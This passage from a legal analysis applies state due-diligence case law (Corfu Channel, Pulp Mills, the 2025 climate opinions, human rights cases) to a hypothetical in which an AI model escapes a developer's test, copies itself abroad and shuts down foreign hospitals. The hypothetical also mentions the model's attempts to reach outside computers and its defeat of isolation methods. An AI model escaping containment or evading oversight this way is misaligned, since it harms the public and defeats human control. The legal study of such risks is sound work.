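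Uganda brought a claim of its own. Before May 1997, when the Congo was still called Zaire, armed groups had attacked Uganda from the mountains along the border. Uganda argued that Zaire had wrongly tolerated them. The Court disagreed, finding that neither government had been able to stop the groups' activities and that Zaire's inaction therefore did not amount to toleration.

Two judges thought this was too generous. Judge Kooijmans said that a state with a duty of vigilance should show the efforts it had made and the difficulties it had met. Judge Tomka said that neither difficult terrain nor the absence of government institutions in an area removes the duty, since such places would otherwise become safe havens. Their objection is fair, because a government that makes no attempt often cannot know what it could have achieved. But a court cannot reasonably require a state to defeat an army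 it has no means of reaching.

D is much easier to reach than rebels in the mountains. It has an office, a bank account and an electricity supply, so H would struggle to argue that it could not control D. H might have a better argument about the escaped model. If the model had copied itself to thousands of computers in other countries before anyone noticed, H might be as powerless over the copies as Zaire was over the rebels. V would then do better to base its claim on what H failed to do before the escape.

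### Which state is the host

So far, D has done all its work in H, but a real developer may spread its business over several states. Suppose D is registered and managed in H, trains and tests its models in State T, and serves customers from computers in State S.

| State | What it can most easily learn | What it can most easily stop |
|---|---|---|
| H, where D is registered | D's plans, internal reports and test results | A decision by D's managers, wherever D carries it out |
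| T, where D trains and tests | The size of the data centre and the activity inside it | The training run or the test itself |
| S, where D serves customers | Customers' use of the model and its outgoing traffic | Access to the model through those computers |

If the model escapes from a test in T, the 2001 articles on prevention apply first to T. Under their commentary, when several states have jurisdiction over the same activity, territorial jurisdiction prevails. This rule suits a factory, because the state where it stands can send an inspector. It works less well for AI, because officials in T may see only a building full of computers, while the people who understand the danger work in H.

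The articles also cover activities that are "otherwise" under a state's jurisdiction or control, which gives V an argument against H. H cannot send police into T without permission, but it can order D's managers at home to cancel the test. H would reply that the priority for territory leaves the duty with T, but this is less convincing if H knew about the danger and T did not. The genocide judgment also supports the idea that several states can have duties at once, each according to what it knows and can do, although it concerned a different kind of duty.

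The answer changes if the harm comes from a customer. If a criminal in S uses the public service to attack V, S can investigate the criminal and block the connection. T's link to the attack is much weaker, because the model's training there may have ended months ago. H may still be able to make D suspend the account. No court has decided how states should divide these duties for AI, and without an agreement each government could wait for another to act. V should therefore warn all three, so that at least none of them can claim it didn't know.

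### Federal systems and weak laws

Suppose H is a federation, and only its provinces may regulate data centres. Officials in the province where D works read the report but never tell the central government. Since the province's conduct is H's conduct, its knowledge should count as H's knowledge, even if the central government knew nothing.

Lacking the legal authority to act is different from lacking the practical ability to act. If H's officials could find D and shut down its computers but had no statute allowing them to do so, the Alabama award suggests that H should have changed its law. Zaire could not reach the rebels, and a new statute would not have solved that. Parliament may need a year to pass a law, while D's report gave H only three months, so H could fairly say that it did not have time to create a full licensing system. V would answer that a law giving H emergency power to stop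 a dangerous test could be much shorter, and that H should have started earlier if the danger was foreseeable before the report.

International law can also limit what H can do. H may not seize servers in T by force, and it must respect the human rights of D's staff and customers. These limits are a better excuse than a gap in H's own legislation, because H cannot remove them by itself.

### After the weights become public

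A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. If D publishes the weights and thousands of people download copies, H can order D to delete its own files but cannot recall those copies.

H therefore has the most power before publication. If H knew, or should have known, that release posed a serious danger to other states, V can argue that H had to delay or prevent the release. H could not defend itself against that claim by showing that it was later unable to recover the copies. But if D published the weights without warning and nobody could reasonably have foreseen the danger, V would have to base its claim on what H did afterwards.

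Even then, H could order websites within its jurisdiction to remove the files, which might slow their spread. It could stop D from publishing a more dangerous version, investigate people in H who misuse the model, and give other states the technical information they need to recognise an attack. H could also tell V which weaknesses the model is good at exploiting, so that V's hospitals can fix them.

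The Corfu Channel judgment particularly supports a duty to warn, which Albania owed whether or not it could have removed the mines in time. Azevedo thought that a state that knows of a danger must make it known even if it cannot prevent the consequences. For H, sending a warning would take little effort and would not require control over any downloaded copy.

Publication also changes which other states can stop an attack. If a group in State W downloads the weights and uses them against V, H may not know about it or have authority over the group, but W can search the group's premises and seize its computers. Once W learns of the attack, V's strongest claim for failure to stop it may be against W, even though W had no part in creating the model.

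## How much care is enough

Suppose a tribunal accepts that H owed V a duty of prevention, knew what D's model could do and had the power to stop the test. V still has to show that H took too little care, because the duty does not require H to succeed in preventing harm.

The usual measure is the care expected of "a good Government", a phrase from the International Law Commission's commentary on its 2001 prevention articles. Such a government has laws on dangerous activities and enough money and staff to control and monitor them. The required care rises with the danger, so the most hazardous activities call for stricter rules and more vigorous enforcement. Roma Tre University's *Due Diligence Obligations of States Cooperating in Migration Management* (2025) adds that the vulnerability of the people at risk can also raise the standard. An injured state could therefore argue that more care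 was owed because its hospital patients were at risk.

In November 1986 a fire broke out at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel, and the water used to fight it washed chemicals into the Rhine, which carried them into Germany. According to the Commission, the Swiss government acknowledged a lack of due diligence because it had not prevented the accident through adequate regulation of its pharmaceutical industry. The Commission took this from newspaper reports and a journal article, and no court decided how much regulation would have been adequate. But the case closely resembles V's complaint, since it involved a private company's accident and a government that had regulated poorly.

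### The steps in the 2001 articles

The prevention articles turn this general measure into a sequence of steps. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). They are not a treaty, so a step binds H only if that step reflects customary law. The ICJ has confirmed some of the steps as customary law for the environment.

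Under Article 3, a state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm or, if it cannot, to reduce the risk as far as possible. Article 5 requires the state to put in place the laws, administration and monitoring needed to do this. Where private companies carry out the activity, the Commission limited the state's task to setting up a suitable regulatory framework and applying it, so H would not have to run D's laboratory.

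Article 6 requires the state's permission before a dangerous activity begins, and again before any major change to it. If H had licensed D when its models could only draft letters, D would have needed new permission once a model could break into networks. Companies already operating when the rules take effect also need permission, although the state may give them time to comply. If D broke the terms of its licence, H would have to act, and if necessary withdraw the licence.

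Under Article 7, the state must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm to people, property and the environment abroad. D could carry out the assessment itself, but the Commission presumed that the government would choose an authority to evaluate it and would accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. H therefore could not blame D for an optimistic assessment that H's own officials had approved.

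If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, Article 8 requires the state to notify the countries likely to be affected and send them the technical information. It must then wait up to six months for their reply before it decides. D's model escaped three months after D published its report, so H might still have been waiting for V's reply when the test took place.

This procedure fits AI badly. A chemical plant takes years to build, but a developer may replace a model within six months. A plant also threatens only a few neighbouring states, whereas an escaped model could reach almost any country, and H might have to notify all of them. The Commission suggested using international organisations to exchange information that concerns many states, which would help with the number of states to notify but not with the speed at which models are replaced.

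Article 9 requires consultations in good faith if either state asks for them. If the talks failed, H could still license the test without V's consent, provided it took V's interests into account.

Article 10 lists what the two governments should weigh, including the risk, the benefits of the activity and the cost of prevention. H might point to medicines that D's models help to discover, while V might point to the low cost of unplugging a test machine. The Commission thought prevention should not cost so much that the activity stops being viable. If V offered to share the cost, H might have to accept more expensive precautions. V's own standards matter too, so its case would be weaker if it let its developers test similar models on connected machines.

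If H had notified nobody, V could have asked for notification under Article 11. A state can do this if it has reasonable grounds to fear significant harm and sets out its reasons in writing. V could have relied on D's published report for its reasons. H would have had to grant the request or explain its refusal in writing, and V could then have demanded consultations. During the consultations, H would have had to introduce feasible precautions if V asked for them and, where appropriate, suspend the tests for a reasonable time.

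Article 12 requires both states to keep exchanging relevant information while the activity continues. Article 14 allows a state to withhold industrial secrets and information vital to national security, but the state must still share as much as it can. H could keep D's model weights secret and still tell V which kinds of hospital network were at risk.

### Pulp Mills and the enforcement of rules

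The leading case on enforcement is the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). The river forms part of the border between the two countries. Under a 1975 treaty, each had to inform a joint commission before allowing works that might significantly affect the river. According to Payne's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Uruguay authorised one of the world's largest pulp mills in 2005 despite strenuous objections from Argentina. The mill began production in November 2007.

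Argentina won only part of its case. The Court held, by 13 votes to 1, that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties by authorising works before properly informing the commission and Argentina. It also held, by 11 votes to 3, that Uruguay had not broken its duties to protect the river from pollution. Argentina wanted the mill dismantled, but the Court considered its finding of a procedural breach sufficient redress.

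The International Court of Justice's 2010 judgment in Pulp Mills is best known for its explanation of due diligence. A state must adopt appropriate rules and also show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", which includes monitoring private companies. The Court was interpreting a 1975 treaty about the River Uruguay, but its 2025 climate opinion quoted the passage to explain a customary duty that binds every state.

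On pollution, the Court found "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had lacked due diligence (quoted in Cariboni (2010), *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*). Among other claims, Argentina blamed the mill for an algal bloom in February 2009, but the Court was not satisfied that the mill had caused it. Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma dissented, objecting that the Court had assessed complicated scientific evidence without appointing its own experts. Their criticism is a good one, and V should ask for court-appointed experts at the start, because a dispute over how a model escaped could be harder to follow than one over phosphorus.

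The Court also decided that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment before an industrial project that may cause significant harm across a border, particularly to a shared resource. A state that omits the assessment has not exercised due diligence. The Court left the contents of the assessment largely to each state's own law, but a state must still take due care in carrying out the assessment.

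### The 2011 opinion on seabed mining

Pulp Mills concerned a factory on a state's own territory. A year later, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) considered private companies that planned to work far from the state responsible for supervising them. A company can mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction only if a state sponsors it. Nauru, a small Pacific island state, had sponsored such a company but could not afford to pay for a serious accident. At Nauru's suggestion, the international body that regulates this mining asked the Chamber what sponsoring states had to do.

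The Chamber answered that a sponsoring state must make its best efforts to ensure that the company follows the rules, but need not guarantee that it will. The state needs laws, regulations and administrative measures. A private contract with the company is not enough, partly because outsiders cannot easily check it. If D had only signed a confidential promise to H to test its models safely, that promise would not show that H had regulated D.

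The Chamber said that the care due diligence requires can vary with risk and with knowledge. Riskier activities need stricter supervision, so a state must watch a company more closely when the company is mining than when it is only looking for minerals. The standard can also rise as knowledge improves. Regulations from 2000 on one type of mineral required the best available technology, while 2010 regulations on another type also required the best environmental practices. The Chamber read the later standard into the older rules because it saw no reason for the difference except that knowledge had advanced.

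By the same reasoning, H could not use one set of precautions for every model. Checks that are enough for a model that writes advertising copy would not be enough for one that finds weaknesses in hospital networks. A method of isolating tests that was approved last year might also be inadequate if researchers had since shown that models could defeat it.

### Costa Rica, Nicaragua and the first look at risk

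A government has to commission a full assessment of only some of the things its companies do. The ICJ explained when an assessment is required in 2015, when it decided two cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua together. Nicaragua had been dredging the San Juan River, near their border. Costa Rica had built a road, about 108 kilometres of which ran beside the river. Each country complained that the other had not assessed the effects of its work.

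According to the Court, before starting an activity, a state must find out whether it risks causing significant transboundary harm. If there is a risk, the state must carry out an environmental impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the country that could be harmed, where this is necessary to decide on precautions.

Nicaragua won on the dredging because the planned work carried no such risk and so needed no assessment. Costa Rica lost on the road because it had not assessed the project in advance, even though the road was large, close to the river, and upstream of protected wetlands. Costa Rica argued that its dispute with Nicaragua had created an emergency, but the Court found no emergency that justified skipping the assessment. Studies done after most of the work was finished could not replace it.

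Nicaragua had not shown that the road caused significant harm. Even on Nicaragua's own figures, the road added at most two per cent to the river's sediment. Costa Rica had still broken international law, because it had failed in its duty to assess the risk beforehand.

H could fail in the same way. The dredging decision would help H if its officials made a competent initial assessment and concluded that D's test posed no significant risk, but the road decision would help V if they never made one.

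Procedural duties like these are easier to enforce than a general duty to be careful, because V can ask for the assessment and H either has one or does not. Lawyers disagree about whether they are otherwise an improvement. *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Jahn, Vinken and El Mahmoud, 2026) describes critics who think that procedure can take the place of agreement on what states must achieve, and defenders who believe it makes governments more accountable and lets firmer duties develop. Pulp Mills gives the critics some support, since Uruguay breached its procedural duties and still kept the mill.

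### The climate opinions and "stringent" care

In May 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) answered questions from a group of small island states about climate change and the sea. It decided that greenhouse gas emissions can be marine pollution and that states must use due diligence to prevent, reduce and control them. It called the standard stringent because the harm could be serious and irreversible, and said it could be even stricter for pollution that affects other states.

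The ICJ followed in July 2025. In the opinion, as the United Nations published it, the Court set out seven elements that are particularly relevant to due diligence. They were written for the environment, but V could use them to question H about D's test:

| Element | What the Court expects | What V could ask H |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate measures | Laws, procedures and enforcement that cover private companies | Who could stop the test, and did they try? |
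| Science and technology | An active search for evidence, and use of readily available safeguards | Did officials examine the model or only wait for D's report? |
| International standards | Attention to current standards, including non-binding ones | Which security standards did H apply? |
| Capabilities | More from states with greater means | What could H afford? |
| Precaution | No delay merely because the science is uncertain | Did H wait for experts to agree? |
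| Risk assessment | An assessment suited to the type of risk | Who assessed the test before it ran? |
| Notification and consultation | Contact with other states where needed to settle on precautions | Did H warn V? |

The Court accepted that these elements can be difficult to apply, but said a tribunal should decide objectively whether a state has met them. H's sincere belief that it had done enough would therefore not be a defence.

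The Court also called the standard for the climate "stringent" and said that it required heightened vigilance. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, reads this as a higher standard under which states must do their utmost, and in particular must make climate plans that represent their highest possible ambition. This is a fair reading, but the phrase about ambition comes from the Paris Agreement, so it offers little guidance on what a stringent standard would require for subjects the treaty does not cover.

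Ridings lists the word "stringent" among the problems that the climate opinions left unsolved, since neither ITLOS nor the ICJ explained what a stringent standard requires beyond what a lower one would. Her criticism is justified, because the ICJ explained why the climate deserves a demanding standard but named no measure that a stringent standard requires and an ordinary one does not. This is partly because the judges were answering general questions and did not have to decide whether any particular government had done enough. Ridings still thinks the word matters, because due diligence can no longer mean whatever a government wants.

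Suppose H inspects D once a year. That might be reasonable for an ordinary chemical plant. V could argue that a stringent standard required an inspector to be present before every test of a model with dangerous abilities. H might reply that quarterly visits would have been enough. The word "stringent" makes V's argument more attractive but does not specify how often H had to inspect.

Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2025), by the climate lawyer Harro van Asselt, similarly criticises the ICJ for saying little about how states should regulate companies, when the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had given such detail only three weeks earlier. That court told states to require companies to disclose their emissions and to supervise more closely those whose activities create greater risks. Under the same approach to AI, H could inspect D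 and a handful of similar developers closely while leaving a thousand small software firms alone. But the Inter-American Court based its opinion largely on regional human rights law, so the opinion supports V only indirectly.

It is also uncertain whether the stringent standard would apply to AI. The ICJ stressed that the best available science had "indisputably established" the risk to the climate, and H would argue that no assessment of AI has the same standing. V could reasonably reply that the Court also said the standard becomes more demanding when harm is more likely or more serious. A model that can shut down hospitals would justify a good deal of care even if experts disagreed about how likely that was.

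### Precaution when the science is uncertain

Precaution means acting against a serious possible harm before the science is certain. Its best-known formulation is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under this principle, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a state may not postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation because full scientific certainty is lacking.

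Precaution requires a state to act on plausible risks, not on every fear. The Seabed Disputes Chamber said that a state would fail in its due diligence if it disregarded "plausible indications of potential risks", and the ICJ agreed in 2025. The measures required are also limited to those that are "cost-effective".

Suppose an early version of D's model tried to reach outside computers in 3 of 200 trials, and the experts H consults are evenly split on whether it could succeed. If D could disconnect the test machines for 50,000 dollars, H could not wait for the experts to agree before acting. It would be much harder to show, on the same evidence, that precaution required H to ban all AI research.

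Lawyers still disagree about whether precaution is a separate rule of customary law. In a trade dispute over hormone-treated beef in the 1990s, the European Communities argued that it was, while the United States called it an approach, not a rule. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide the question. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber saw only a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. The ICJ's 2025 opinion treats precaution as a guide to the care that states owe under the duty of prevention, but does not declare it a separate customary rule.

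If H owed V a duty of prevention, V could argue that H failed to exercise due diligence by ignoring a plausible danger, so V probably does not need a separate rule. The harder problem for V is that Principle 15 and the ICJ's opinion both concern the environment. The Commission's commentary helps V a little, because it includes precaution in a duty that also protects people and property.

#### Who has to prove it

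In Pulp Mills, Argentina argued that the precautionary approach reversed the burden of proof, requiring Uruguay to prove that the mill would not cause significant damage. The ICJ disagreed, starting from the general rule that a party must prove the facts it asserts. It accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting the 1975 treaty, but said this did not mean that the approach shifted the burden. It also found nothing in the treaty that placed the burden equally on both sides.

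The Court's reasons were brief but persuasive. Precaution is a guide for governments acting under uncertainty about the future, and it does not settle who should lose a case when the evidence about the past is incomplete. If Argentina had been right, a state could have brought a case with little more than a suspicion, and its neighbour would have had to prove that a factory was safe, which is sometimes impossible.

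The rule can still be harsh on V, because H and D hold most of the evidence. The Court softened it by saying that the other side should cooperate by providing the evidence it has, and under the Corfu Channel judgment V can rely on circumstantial evidence. In 2025 the Court said that a state outside the climate treaties must itself show that its policies satisfy customary law. That exception would not help V much, because those treaties provide a benchmark for judging such policies and V has no similar treaty on escaped software.

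### Whether poorer states owe less care

A state with fewer resources generally owes less care. The International Law Commission considered a state's economic level relevant but not grounds for exemption, and thought that any government should be vigilant and monitor dangerous activities on its territory. In 2025 the ICJ took a similar view and added that the care a state owes increases as it develops. It also declined to divide countries simply into developed and developing, because each country's own circumstances matter.

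The Seabed Disputes Chamber was more cautious in 2011, holding that the general duties of sponsoring states apply equally to rich and poor states. Otherwise, mining companies might set up subsidiaries in poor countries to get weaker supervision, as shipowners do when they register ships under flags of convenience. But the Chamber accepted that the precautionary approach could require more of states with greater scientific and technical ability.

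Both positions have merit. It would be unfair to expect a country with four computer specialists in its government to inspect a laboratory as well as one with four thousand can, but the Chamber's worry about subsidiaries also applies to D.

The care expected of a poor state can depend on the kind of activity. A poor country cannot quickly close an old power station on which its people depend, but it can refuse to license a new laboratory that it cannot supervise. It can also make the company pay for much of the supervision. According to the Commission, operators should bear the costs of prevention so far as they are responsible for the activity, although the state should fund its own administration. If D earned five billion dollars a year, a poor host state could require it to pay for independent inspectors as a condition of its licence. The state's poverty would then excuse less sophisticated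 inspections, but would hardly excuse a decision to leave D unsupervised.

### Whether following industry practice is enough

H might argue that D isolated its tests the way every other leading developer did, and that no government could reasonably have asked for more. Industry practice is relevant evidence. In Pulp Mills, the Court compared the mill with a 2001 European document on the best available techniques for making pulp and paper, which both governments had treated as the industry standard. The Court found no evidence that the mill's discharges fell short of that standard, which helped Uruguay.

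That document, however, was a public benchmark as well as a description of what mills usually did. The International Law Commission likewise referred to accepted international standards, and warned that a procedure considered reasonable today may not be later. The ICJ expects states to use readily available technology against a risk. Under either approach, widespread carelessness among companies does not lower the legal standard.

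Common practice can fall short of reasonable care, as the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) shows. Two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios and heard the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. The court still found the tugs unseaworthy, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device. The decision does not bind states, but international tribunals have borrowed from American domestic law before, as in *Trail Smelter*.

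The comparison applies only indirectly to H, because the tribunal would be judging a government and not a developer. If D followed a standard that independent experts had written and H had checked, H would have a strong defence. If five competing developers had adopted the same cheap method and H had never examined it, their agreement would prove little. H's defence would be weaker still if D's own report had shown that the method was failing.

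### Three versions of State H

Assume for all three versions that the duty of prevention covers AI and that H is a wealthy country.

**H has no rules.** In this original case, H has no licences or inspections and would fail almost every element in the ICJ's list. It might point to its ordinary criminal law against computer intrusion, but that law punishes people after an attack and does little to prevent a laboratory accident. The lack of time after D's report may excuse H for having no licensing system, but not for failing to ask D what it was testing or to order it to disconnect the machines.

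**H has rules but never enforces them.** Two years ago, H's parliament passed a law requiring developers to isolate dangerous tests. The inspectorate has three employees and has never visited D or opened its reports. D connected the test to the internet to save time. H would probably lose under Pulp Mills, because due diligence requires vigilant enforcement as well as a law. The law might strengthen V's case, since it shows that H understood the danger and knew how to reduce it.

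H could reply that no government inspects every company and that it had to set priorities. This would be convincing if its inspectors had been busy with more dangerous laboratories, but not if they had been idle and D was one of five developers in the country with such a model.

**H enforces good rules and the harm happens anyway.** H assessed the test, hired outside specialists, ordered D to isolate the machines and inspected them the day before. The model then escaped, either through a flaw nobody had discovered or because an engineer secretly connected a cable after the inspectors left. H cut off the machines within an hour of learning of the escape and sent V everything it knew. V's hospitals still lost four days, but H would probably not have breached the duty, because it took as much care as the danger required.

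The result could change if H's assessment had shown a significant risk to foreign hospitals and H had never notified V. As in Pulp Mills, a tribunal might then hold that H had supervised the company properly but had breached its duty to notify V.

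## Duties to protect individuals and to punish those who harm them

State H took proper care in the last example, but it still has duties after V's hospitals are running again. Besides the duties states owe each other over dangerous activities, international law requires governments to protect individuals and to investigate and punish those who harm them. A government can take every proper precaution before an accident and still break the law afterwards by letting the people responsible go free.

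### Americans killed in Mexico

The oldest of these rules protect foreigners. A state that lets foreigners live and work on its territory owes them a basic level of protection, and their home government can bring a claim if the state fails to provide it. In the 1920s the United States and Mexico set up a commission to decide such claims between them.

In July 1918 a dismissed worker shot dead Byron Everett Janes, the American superintendent of a mine in northern Mexico. Several people saw the shooting, and the local police soon knew who had done it. The killer left on foot, but the police took more than an hour to set out after him and never caught him. In the *Laura M. B. Janes Case* (1926), the General Claims Commission held Mexico responsible for failing to arrest and punish him.

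Some earlier tribunals had reasoned that a government that leaves a murderer unpunished approves of the murder and becomes a kind of accomplice. On that theory, Mexico would have owed the family whatever the killer owed them. The General Claims Commission rejected it because doing nothing after a crime is different from taking part in it, and nobody had shown that Mexico could have prevented the shooting. The Commission therefore assessed damages only for the distress and indignity the family suffered from seeing the killer go free, not for the loss of a husband and father.

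The ICJ later drew the same distinction between private acts and state omissions in the Tehran Hostages case. Because of this distinction, V cannot simply claim compensation from H for the whole outage if H's only fault is a poor investigation.

A month before Janes, the General Claims Commission, with the same commissioners, had dismissed a similar claim in *L. F. H. Neer and Pauline Neer (U.S.A.) v. United Mexican States* (1926). In 1924 armed men stopped Paul Neer, another American mine superintendent, as he rode home with his wife, and killed him. The Mexican authorities examined the scene that night and arrested some suspects, but released them for lack of evidence. The commissioners accepted that there might have been better methods, but held that a state is responsible only if its conduct amounts to an outrage or falls so far below international standards that every reasonable person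 would recognize the failure.

The two decisions can be reconciled by looking at what the police knew. In Neer they did not know whom to look for, while in Janes they knew the suspect's name and later received reports of where he was hiding. An international tribunal is poorly placed to criticise how police handled the first night of an investigation, but it can easily see that they ignored a credible report of a suspect's whereabouts.

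A state that catches an offender can still breach its duty to punish if the sentence is too light. A Mexican judge sentenced a Mexican man to two months in prison for shooting the American George Kennedy and leaving him permanently disabled. The General Claims Commission held the sentence inadequate, although it found no failure to protect Kennedy beforehand. The Commission also treated protection and pursuit as separate issues in *J. J. Boyd (U.S.A.) v. United Mexican States* (1928). Mexico had not failed to protect an American murdered in a thinly populated area fifty miles from the nearest forces, but the commissioners still had to consider how it had searched for the killer.

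These cases help V only in part because all the victims were in Mexico, whereas the patients in V's own hospitals were never in H. If the escaped model had also shut down a hospital in H, and a patient from V had died there, V could rely on Janes directly.

### The duty to investigate everyone's case

Human rights treaties extend this protection to everyone within a state's jurisdiction, including its own citizens. On 12 September 1981, heavily armed men in civilian clothes, driving a car without number plates, kidnapped Manfredo Velásquez, a Honduran student, from a car park in Tegucigalpa. He never returned. Between 100 and 150 people disappeared in Honduras from 1981 to 1984, mostly in similar ways.

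In its 1988 judgment in *Velásquez Rodríguez*, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that the kidnappers had acted under cover of public authority. It added that Honduras would have been responsible even without proof of this. When a private or unidentified person violates someone's rights, a state can still be responsible for "the lack of due diligence to prevent the violation or to respond to it".

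The judges explained that such diligence requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent violations, seriously investigate those that occur, identify and punish the people responsible, and ensure that victims receive compensation. A violation does not in itself prove that the state failed in its duty to prevent it, and an honest investigation may find nothing. But the state must look for the truth on its own initiative rather than leave the work to the victim's family.

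Honduras had done almost none of this. Its courts did not process any of the three habeas corpus petitions filed for Velásquez. Officials often asked victims' relatives for conclusive proof. The government eventually offered an investigation, but the armed forces, the main suspects, carried it out.

The Court also said that a government that does not seriously investigate private crimes in a sense aids the criminals. This resembles the complicity theory that the commissioners rejected in Janes, but probably only in wording, since the Court had already said that responsibility comes from the lack of diligence and not from the private act itself.

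### How immediate the danger must be

In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights considered how much warning a government needs before it has to protect someone. A London teacher, Paul Paget-Lewis, had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. The school told the police about its concerns in 1987, someone vandalised the Osmans' home, and Paget-Lewis made several veiled threats. In March 1988 he shot and killed Ahmet's father, Ali, and wounded Ahmet.

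The judges held that the right to life can require the police to protect one private person from another. The family had to show that the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of "a real and immediate risk to the life" of an identified person, and failed to take reasonable measures within their powers. Constructive knowledge is therefore enough for this duty, a point that Corfu Channel left unsettled. The judges rejected as too rigid the British government's argument that only gross negligence or wilful disregard should count, so their standard is easier for victims to meet than the one in Neer.

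The Osmans still lost their right-to-life claim. A psychiatrist had seen Paget-Lewis three times and found no mental illness, nobody could link him to the vandalism, and the police could not reasonably have understood his threats as aimed at the family. The judges also warned against placing an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities.

The families of V's patients would struggle to meet this test for the three months before the outage, because D's report did not identify any hospital and nobody knew whether the model would escape. They would have a better argument from the first morning of the outage, when V could tell H which wards had lost their equipment.

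Under European human rights case law, a state must have rules on the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous industrial activities, even when no particular person is in immediate danger. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a rubbish tip in Istanbul. In 1991 experts warned the authorities that methane in the tip could explode. It exploded in 1993, and the waste buried nearby homes and killed 39 people. The European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to protect the residents. It found a further violation in the criminal proceedings, which ended in suspended fines of less than ten euros each for two mayors.

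Like the experts' warning about the tip, D's report drew attention to a dangerous site before anyone knew who would suffer. The Turkish authorities knew where the waste would fall, so the comparison is weaker if H had no reason to think the model could leave D's computers.

### What the 2025 opinion adds on companies

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has gone furthest in applying these duties to business. Its advisory opinion *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), requested by Chile and Colombia, establishes an "enhanced due diligence standard" for the climate emergency, according to Celorio's *Advisory Opinion 32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025). Verfassungsblog's *Enhanced Due Diligence* (2025) likewise treats this as a new legal standard for the region.

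The Inter-American Court said more about what "enhanced" due diligence requires than the ICJ did about "stringent" due diligence. It expects governments to assess risks thoroughly, use the best available science, monitor the effects of their measures and supervise companies. According to a Verfassungsblog post, the opinion addresses corporate conduct mainly by holding states accountable for failing to regulate and oversee companies. V makes the same complaint about H, but over escaped software rather than emissions.

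H would still object, as it would to the ICJ's standard, that the danger from AI is less well established than climate change.

### Whether victims abroad can complain

Human rights treaties normally require a state to protect only people within its jurisdiction. V's patients live under V's laws, so H will argue that it owes them nothing under these treaties, even if it supervised D badly. The two regional courts disagree about whether to accept this argument.

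The Inter-American Court of Human Rights addressed the problem in *The Environment and Human Rights* (2017), an advisory opinion requested by Colombia. No human rights tribunal had considered cross-border environmental harm before, according to the American Society of International Law's commentary, *Inter-American Court of Human Rights’ Advisory Opinion on the Environment*. Tribunals had generally recognized jurisdiction abroad only when a state controlled foreign territory or its agents controlled the victim. The Court accepted that jurisdiction can also cover activities inside a state that have effects abroad. A state that controls the source of the harm can therefore owe duties to people injured in other countries.

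Under this approach, H controls D's laboratory and may owe a duty to V's patients. But the Inter-American Court of Human Rights calls jurisdiction beyond a state's territory exceptional in its summary of the opinion. Dipublico's *A New Extraterritorial Jurisdictional Link Recognised by the IACtHR*, a reposted legal commentary, supports parts of the new test but criticizes the Court for giving no comprehensive guidance on the test's limits.

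Those limits worried the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024). Six young people in Portugal complained that governments across Europe had done too little about climate change. They argued that a state has jurisdiction over people abroad if it controls their "Convention interests", meaning the things the European Convention on Human Rights protects, such as life and health.

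The judges accepted that states have ultimate control over public and private emissions on their territory, that those emissions affect people elsewhere, and that climate change is an existential problem for humanity. But they held that jurisdiction requires control over the person, not just the person's interests, so a government does not acquire it merely because its decisions affect somebody abroad. Otherwise, almost anyone in the world could bring a claim against any European government over its climate policy. The judges knew about the Inter-American approach and declined to follow it.

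They also dismissed the claim against Portugal, where the six lived, because the applicants had not first gone to the Portuguese courts. V's patients should therefore sue in H before going to an international tribunal, unless H's courts offer no effective remedy.

Verfassungsblog's *States' Extraterritorial Jurisdiction for Climate-Related Impacts* (2024) criticises the decision for leaving a gap in protection. The judges' fear of unlimited claims is reasonable for greenhouse gases, which come from ordinary activities such as heating and farming worldwide. It is much less convincing for D's accident, which started in one laboratory during one test. V's patients could point out that the judges contrasted emissions with harm from "specific installations". The patients would probably still lose in Strasbourg, because H never had control over them, but their case for an exception would be stronger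 than the one in *Duarte Agostinho*.

In earlier cases, the European judges held that a state that starts its own criminal investigation into a death abroad can owe the victim's relatives a proper investigation. If H opened an inquiry into D and then let it lapse, families in V might be able to complain about that, even though they could not complain about H's lack of licensing. However, the rule may discourage governments from starting such investigations.

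The choice of treaty can decide a case before the question of diligence arises. The United States has not ratified the American Convention, which the Inter-American Court interprets, so no patient, American or foreign, could use that treaty against it. V could still bring its own claim as a state. In *Duarte Agostinho* the judges distinguished human rights law from the rules on transboundary harm, which mainly govern relations between states.

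### Precaution, the right to life and human extinction

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, use human rights law to argue that states must regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI may threaten human survival, although experts disagree about whether it does and how likely a disaster is.
2. Precaution is a general principle of international law, and it covers this threat as well as damage to the environment.
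3. The principle requires states to act and does not merely permit them to.
4. The right to life requires states to protect people from grave but uncertain threats, including threats that private companies create.
5. States must therefore regulate the development of AI.

#### Is there enough evidence of a threat?

Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They also write that people generally agree the risk is not zero, but this proves very little because hardly any risk is exactly zero. The survey is better evidence, but it records opinions and doesn't show how a disaster would happen.

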